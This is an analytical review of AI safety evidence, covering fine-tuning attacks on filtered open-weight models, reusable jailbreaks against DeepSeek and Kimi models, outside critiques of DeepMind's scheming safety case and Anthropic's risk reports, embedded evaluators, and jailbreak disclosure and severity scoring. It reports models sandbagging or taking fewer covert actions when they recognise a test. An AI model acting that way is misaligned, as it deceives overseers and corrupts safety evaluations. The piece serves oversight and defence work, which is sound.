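*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo et al., October 2026) retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers modified the filtered model in a way that took little compute and left its answers the same but changed how quickly it learned. They then trained it on questions from a biology benchmark. After 293 steps, it answered 69.3% of those questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the unmodified filtered model. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. The filtered model's original advantage may therefore have come partly from the form of its parameters,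 not only from missing knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues call the earlier results "simply artifacts", which goes too far. The altered filtered model scored 54% on questions kept out of the training, still below the unfiltered model's 60%, though three runs of each are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that gap. The attack was also far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' attack, and it trained the model on questions instead of scientific papers. Elsewhere, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, which is fairer.

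Other recent work still favours intervening early. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that, in its largest models, filtering was up to ten times as robust as a leading method for making a trained model forget. But it also found that as models grew, the amount of harmful fine-tuning needed to recover what filtering had removed fell relative to the amount of original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during the main training run. Their model then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. It had only 1 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the larger models that matter most.

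In a safety case, a developer can write that the model resisted a particular fine-tuning attack, with a stated amount of data and computation, as of a certain date. It shouldn't write just that the model "resists fine-tuning." New papers can test the specific claim, and the developer can decide in advance how far the data or computation needed for an attack must fall before the conclusion changes.

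### An old jailbreak on a new model

Open-weight models can also fail to simpler attacks that need no fine-tuning. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every direct harmful request. But a jailbreak shared on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged in every area tested and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other simple attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

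DeepSeek could have prevented this without any forecasting, by collecting the jailbreaks published for the previous model and running them on the new one before release. FAR.AI's tests don't show whether nobody at DeepSeek saw the post or somebody did and the company released the model anyway.

V4-Pro's abilities, which CAISI put about eight months behind those of the leading models, limited the consequences. But that gap is short compared with the years that the flawed weights will circulate.

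In November 2026, FAR.AI found much the same problem in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, and on up to 99.4% when the researchers used one short, reusable piece of text. FAR.AI had described an attack of the same general type in its report on DeepSeek six months earlier, so Moonshot could have learned of the danger from a published test of a competitor's model.

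By contrast, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Both models are closed, and classifiers provide much of Fable 5's protection. Moonshot could add similar classifiers to its hosted service, but it couldn't make people who download its models use them.

Moonshot took a different precaution against hacking by removing cyber-related data from its new Kimi model's training while keeping general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its earlier model, Kimi K3, was well behind the frontier in a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps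 in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

In December, UK AISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks and found that it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on one network in 3 of 10 tries, and Mythos 5 did so in 2. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

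Moonshot may still have met its stated aim, since matching a model from June doesn't extend the frontier. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations because of these skills, and now anyone can download a model that is comparable, at least on these tests. Removing data probably works less well for hacking than for biology, because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

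A jailbreak of Fable 5 may also add less risk than it did in June, because a free model now provides similar help without a jailbreak.

### After the weights are out

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so it has to do most of its monitoring before release. It should run every published jailbreak it can find, including those for competitors' models, and fine-tune the model as OpenAI did. It then needs a safety margin for attacks that nobody has invented yet. This margin has to last for as long as people might use copies of the model, whereas the margin for a hosted model only has to last until the next review.

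Releasing a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights would give outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still act on them. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service, without needing the weights. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. FAR.AI's report appeared on 9 November. If Moonshot had waited a few more weeks and invited such tests, it could have received the same finding while it could still decide not to publish the weights.

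After release, the developer can warn users, including businesses that build on the model, when a jailbreak works. Those businesses can then add their own classifiers. They should also test their copies again after fine-tuning them, because even harmless training can weaken refusals, as Hossain and colleagues confirmed. Attackers also learn from a warning where to look, but there is less reason for secrecy when no fix is coming. FAR.AI reports patchable flaws to developers and shares unpatchable ones more widely so that others can prepare.

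The developer can also repair the version it hosts, which protects against people who lack the hardware or skill to run the model themselves. It can publish corrected weights, and most honest users will switch to them, but attackers will keep the old copy.

The next model is the best opportunity for a lasting repair, but some repairs have to start much earlier than others. A developer can add a newly published jailbreak to its refusal training shortly before release, but it has to filter training data before the main training run begins. If the next model is already in training when a paper shows that the filter missed something important, the developer may have to restart training or release the model only as a hosted service.

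## Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's risk arguments

Jailbreaks, scaffolds and fine-tuning attacks change what someone can get a model to do. An outsider can also weaken a safety case by finding a step in it that doesn't follow from the evidence. In 2026, reviewers found such steps in Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's risk arguments without defeating any safeguards.

### DeepMind's argument that its model couldn't scheme

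A scheming model pursues a hidden aim while deceiving the people who oversee it. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. They made an inability argument, so they didn't have to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been harder.

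The argument has two premises. First, a scheming model needs two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the best humans, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how people are using it. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. In outline:

severe harm by scheming requires stealth AND awareness

the model lacks stealth OR lacks awareness

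so the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming

DeepMind supported the second premise with 16 tests. Five measured whether a model could reason about oversight and get around it. The other eleven measured whether it could reason about itself and its surroundings to reach a goal, for instance by removing a constraint on its own operation. None of the models tested showed a concerning level of either ability. Phuong and colleagues concluded that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming.

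Because of the "or", the argument still holds if the model has stealth or awareness but not both. If the tests left a 10% chance of each, the chance that the model had both would be 1%, assuming the two sets of tests don't go wrong for the same reason.

### Reviewing the case with Assurance 2.0

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, which aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Somebody must have assessed and openly accepted any doubts that remain.

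The reviewers first read the safety case separately, so that they wouldn't influence each other. They then went through it claim by claim, listing defeaters, and worked out for themselves how the model could cause severe harm. They also checked the sources DeepMind cited and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails.

For the test results, they asked how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

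strength of evidence = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Barrett and colleagues reported the answers in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. The two people who did the exercise found it useful for their own thinking but did not find the output directly useful. Barrett and colleagues also admit that many of the problems were already evident in the first week of reading, at least when they pooled everyone's notes. A developer could probably get much of the benefit of such a review in a fraction of the four person-months this one took.

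### Concerns that narrow the claim

Most of the concerns leave a smaller claim standing.

| Part of DeepMind's case | What the reviewers found | What the case can still support |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm" | The paper gives no threshold in deaths or money | Nothing definite until DeepMind sets a threshold |
| The model | The paper doesn't say whether this includes scaffolds, tools or long-term memory | A claim about the setup that DeepMind tested |
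| "Internal deployment" | This could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | A claim about named teams, once DeepMind names them |
| Valid for the "near future" | The paper names no observation that would end its validity | A claim with an expiry condition |
| The model lacks the abilities | Moderate support for failure on these tests, weak support for a lack of the abilities in real use | "The model did not reliably show these abilities on these tests" |

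The missing expiry condition matters most for monitoring, because without one nobody can say which future paper or test result should reopen the safety case. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and so do the planning and creativity that stealth requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind is therefore working to build the abilities whose absence its safety case depends on.

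### Concerns that break a step

The reviewers' objection to the first premise is more damaging. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to do such harm. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat model to support this reasoning, and called it an intuitive analogy.

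The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary checks missed it, even though nobody had hidden anything.

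Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike outage meets that threshold. The outage refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But both incidents were accidents, so neither shows that a model with poor stealth could cause such harm on purpose. DeepMind could fix this step of its argument by claiming only that severe harm is unlikely and estimating its probability for the systems that the model can reach.

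The same step makes the case less of a pure inability argument than it looks. If the stealth a model needs depends on how closely people monitor it, the case depends on that monitoring too. A Google team could undermine the conclusion by relaxing its code reviews, even with no change in the model and no new research.

Barrett and colleagues judged the paper by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They praise the paper as unusually explicit and say its gaps reflect the state of the field. That seems right, but it unfortunately means that developers that publish less detailed arguments give reviewers less to criticise.

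DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The main text of the review does not mention any answer to the objections or any revision of the safety case. The review is dated April 2026, almost a year after DeepMind's paper. By then, a developer would usually have moved on to newer models.

### When a model recognises the test

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. To sandbag only when it matters, a model has to recognise that it is being tested.

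There is good evidence that models can do this. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of DeepMind's safety case, scored 0.83, meaning that given one random test and one random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92.

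*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, found that recognising a test changes what models do. They took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated than when they didn't. Anti-scheming training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%, but some of that improvement may come from the model noticing the test.

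That study measured how often models misbehave, whereas DeepMind measured whether they can. The two are hard to separate in a stealth test, because the tester asks the model to do something an overseer would dislike. A model that holds back because it suspects a test gets the same score as one that can't do the task.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without stealth fails a test 95% of the time and a model with stealth fails it 20% of the time. A failure is then 4.75 times as likely if the model lacks stealth, so seeing one would raise someone's confidence that the model lacks stealth from 50% to 83%. Now suppose that a stealthy model often recognises the test and holds back, so that it fails 60% of the time. The ratio drops to about 1.6 and the confidence to 61%. Running more tests helps little if the model recognises them all. Recognition could also spoil the stealth tests and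 the awareness tests together, which would remove the backup that the "or" in the argument provided.

Spotting a test is a form of situational awareness, so Needham and colleagues' result bears directly on DeepMind's claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It doesn't refute the claim, because telling a test from a real conversation when asked is easier than using that knowledge, unprompted, to pursue a goal. DeepMind should still have treated the finding as a reason to reopen that part of its safety case. Briefly fine-tuning the model on similar tasks would be a useful check, since a model that has been deliberately underperforming may improve much faster than one learning from scratch.

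Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Outside researchers can at least see from this which findings would weaken the argument.

### Anthropic's report on faster research

The second dispute was about how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A developer sets its safety margins and testing intervals based on how fast it expects models to improve. If progress becomes twice as fast, a margin meant to last six months will last three.

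METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject before. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in a review published in May, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests. It found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR wrote a second review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, so in this case criticism did lead to a planned revision.

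By August, that overlooked possibility had become the main issue. Anthropic's new public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the company's overall speed-up exceeded two. However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

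It's hard to disagree. A speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, but a reader of the public sentence would probably have imagined something like 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found that the report understated the acceleration, and it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

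### How METR estimated the acceleration

On the same day, METR published the larger study behind this review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarises in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

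The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged the ratio to be about 2, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

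When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration is partly an artefact. The benchmarks also cover only well-specified tasks, and many are close to saturated.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would have made it roughly 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic and METR could therefore agree on every measurement but disagree about whether a company has passed a threshold near two, if one counts all acceleration and the other counts only the part due to AI.

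On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers both speed-ups the company observes and those it expects. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

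The statement came five days after METR's publications, but the dates don't show that METR caused it. Anthropic had the underlying data first, and had already written privately in August that a factor of two was plausible. In giving its reason, Anthropic also did not concede METR's point that the July models may already have crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further than METR's official review. On her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

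### What the reviewers could see and publish

METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, but under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) sets out those terms at the start.

| | Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind, April | METR on misalignment, October | METR on acceleration, November |
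|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers saw | Published documents | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, scores of unreleased models and interviews |
| Developer's power over the text | Comments on a draft | Veto and redaction | Redaction of non-public information |
| What the developer removed | Nothing recorded | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The reviewers with the best access could publish the smallest share of the evidence they relied on. METR reports that Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would itself be dangerous. But the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an outside researcher would need to challenge METR. Readers therefore mostly have to trust METR's assessment,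 whereas anyone can dispute whether CrowdStrike is a fair counterexample to DeepMind's premise.

METR could at least say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. Barrett and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for safety cases, in which a developer that has to withhold evidence says that the evidence exists, explains its role in the argument, and shows it to trusted reviewers if possible.

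The companies also had different reasons to answer. DeepMind had published a paper, and the review involved only one round of comments, so it could leave the criticism unanswered. Anthropic had a policy that set a threshold and was preparing to sell shares, which exposes a company to legal liability if it misleads investors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports. As of August it hadn't asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's right to publish is valuable, but it doesn't oblige a company to reply.

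### Reviewers inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators a longer-term place inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company said it couldn't make all its safety information public, so it wanted outsiders to examine the information and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. The company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

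OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, during training, testing and internal use.

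Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might now be unable to reach a definite finding. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers might have taken an inconclusive result as reassuring.

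Embedded reviewers can fill some of the gaps that Barrett's team ran into by finding out which scaffold a model runs in, which teams use it and who checks its work. Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that tests of a finished model come too late for problems that arise during development, and that evaluation awareness limits what those tests can show. Reviewers who watch a model doing real work inside the company depend less on tests that it might recognise.

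Close access also creates conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, a risk Barrett's team did not face because it had no such access.

An embedded team is well placed to judge whether a new paper undermines a premise that the company hasn't published. But neither company has announced that its assessors will specifically follow outside research, and new research will keep appearing after a six-week or four-month assignment ends. A researcher elsewhere who finds a flaw in a type of test may not know that an unpublished safety case relies on it, and has no reason to warn the company unless it publishes at least an outline of its argument.

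## How developers receive and rank jailbreak reports

Someone who finds a jailbreak can guess that the developer would want to know about it, even without seeing its safety case, but several leading developers offer no suitable place to report it. When a report arrives, the developer has to reproduce the jailbreak, judge how serious it is, test it on other models, repair the safeguards, and agree with the researcher on what to publish. The risk may be rising during a delay at any of these steps.

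### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compared the channels open in August and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report a jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research training programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

| Channel | What it covers | Payment | Can the researcher publish? |
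|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty, for accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| OpenAI's bounty, for accepted applicants | Jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bounty | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber programme on the reporting site HackerOne, open to anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

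According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted participants get free access to the company's latest model and classifiers, along with a set of harmful biology questions to try. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy using an internal rubric, at its "sole criteria and discretion". Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which lets them say that they take part but not reveal a jailbreak without consent. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

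Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak works, and the harmful answers may need to stay secret permanently. But the NDAs leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. That company's safety case could contain a false premise that the only person who knows about it isn't free to point out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover only full prompts and harmful answers, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a set period has passed. These are modest requests, and it's hard to see what public benefit the broader terms bring.

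Anthropic asks for much less secrecy about other flaws. The policy for its public bounty on ordinary software bugs supports researchers' right to disclose what they find. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share details after 30 days for the most serious and 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a patch comes out (Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

A patch removes a software flaw from every computer that installs it, whereas a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on a rival's model, or on open-weight copies that nobody can repair. This justifies keeping the prompt secret for longer than the details of a software flaw, but not hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long the repair took.

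Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure made Anthropic's cyber programme more open than its biology bounty, since the cyber programme began after the government suspended Fable 5. They are probably right about the timing, but there is also a stronger case for secrecy in biology, because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be patched after a warning the way software's can.

Researchers also risk trouble for testing at all, because asking a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage rules. Security programmes often include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. But companies often exclude jailbreaks from those programmes, so the promise may not apply. Anthropic welcomes good-faith reports of vulnerabilities in its systems under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), but its bounty page directs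 technical flaws to that policy and handles jailbreaks separately. HackerOne's listings have one field for a standard safe harbour and another for AI research. In the listing for a reporting programme that Anthropic has since closed, the standard field is marked and the AI field is blank. The blank field isn't a refusal to protect AI research, but a cautious researcher would want explicit confirmation.

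A researcher who dislikes a bounty's terms can post the jailbreak online, sell it, or keep quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite mostly critical Hacker News comments about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, including one from someone with relevant interests who thought the NDA was a lot to ask. We can't estimate from a few online comments how many capable researchers stay away. A developer could learn more by counting how many of the people it accepts decline to sign.

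### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says it excludes them because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A user can also fill in a legal form explaining why the answer broke the law in their country, though Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Neither option lets the user describe a method that works on hundreds of different questions, which Google would need to know to repair its safeguards.

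They dispute Google's reason too, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides. It can add some attacks to a classifier's training data quickly, but had to redesign its classifiers to stop others. A slow repair is a reason to hear about the problem early, because a developer that can't fix a jailbreak for months can still restrict access or allow for the jailbreak in its risk estimate.

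SpaceXAI's bounty rules tell people to report "model issues" to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of harmful answers, along with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Somebody at the company may have read the message and acted on it, but he had no way to tell and little reason to write again.

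Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks might help prove that the developer was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this gives companies a perverse incentive not to acknowledge reports, though they accept that understaffing or disorganisation could also be to blame. Ignoring reports seems a poor legal strategy, because the sender keeps a dated copy and an automated reply shows that the report arrived.

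The companies that accept reports also had the stronger safeguards in FAR.AI's tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted the attacks. Four models are too few to show that better reporting caused better safeguards, and a company that takes misuse seriously probably invests in both. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so its tests are not independent support for his argument. But the low cost of jailbreaking Google's and SpaceXAI's models suggests that both companies had a lot to learn from outside reports.

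### Confirming a report

Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, the company will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. Round-the-clock monitoring therefore helps little unless someone is also available at all hours to reproduce the reported jailbreaks.

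Attempts to reproduce a jailbreak can mislead because models answer the same prompt differently each time. A jailbreak that works one time in ten has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, which could lead a developer to dismiss a real finding. With 30 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 4%. A useful report gives the success rate, the exact model and settings, and the full conversation, since one screenshot could show the best of 100 attempts. The developer should also test the live version with all its classifiers, because it may have updated them since the researcher's tests.

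If the jailbreak works, the developer should try it on harder tasks and on its other models, including fine-tuned copies it hosts for customers. It can also search its stored traffic for earlier uses of the technique.

The finding then has to reach the people who maintain the safety case. A team that trains classifiers can block the technique and close the ticket without telling those people that an assumption about the safeguards has failed. In a 2025 report on the safeguards it applies to more dangerous models, Anthropic listed its bug bounty alongside threat intelligence and rapid response, and promised to monitor how far the report's key points still held. The bounty can help with that monitoring only if someone compares each confirmed jailbreak with those points.

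### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which ranks cyber jailbreaks on four axes. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The precedent is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
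|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: no further | 4: expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0: a single software flaw | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to build a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
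| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill an attacker still needs when using the jailbroken model, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill they need at using AI models. If a jailbroken model produces 50 supposed exploits and only two work, capability gain is lower because the attacker needs hacking expertise to identify those two.

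The developer scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise the developer adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

The total sets a minimum level, which the developer may raise if the score seems to understate the danger. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

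The stop rule is necessary because the points are added. Adding them makes sense if they represent multiples of risk, just as adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. But a zero doesn't cancel the other points in a sum, so without the stop rule, a famous, easy jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still be rated serious.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from ordinary tutorials.

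### Scoring a jailbreak by hand

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak that gets a model to write working exploits. The exploits would save a specialist several days, so the developer gives the jailbreak 3 for capability gain. It works on several types of software flaw, so it scores 2 for breadth. An attacker who knew the technique would still need a lot of careful prompting, so it scores 1 for ease of weaponisation. The researcher spent months finding it and has told nobody else, so it scores 0 for discoverability. These scores are invented, and the example assumes that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

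| Axis | When reported | After someone posts a polished prompt | After a free tool can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 3 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Result | 6 points | 12 points | CJS-0 |

The model behaves the same way throughout. The total doubles because other people can now get the technique and use it easily. The finding then drops to the bottom of the scale because they no longer need the technique.

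The same arithmetic can give odd rankings. A universal jailbreak that is public and effortless to use but offers only slight help would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. One that gives expert-level help with every task, but is hard to use and known only to a trusted reporter, would score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. The developer could raise the level of the secret jailbreak but couldn't lower that of the public one. It may well be right to deal with the public one sooner, but the total combines how much harm a jailbreak could do with how soon it could do it, and a government deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know which of these a high score reflects. Publishing separate subtotals for the first two axes and the last two would solve this.

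### Log4Shell and a moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software, to show how other tools affect a jailbreak's rating. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. In December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output provides no capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

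The 2021 version also shows why Anthropic lets developers raise a score. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth because it works on only one flaw, but finding a critical, unknown flaw in software that runs on huge numbers of servers would be an emergency by itself.

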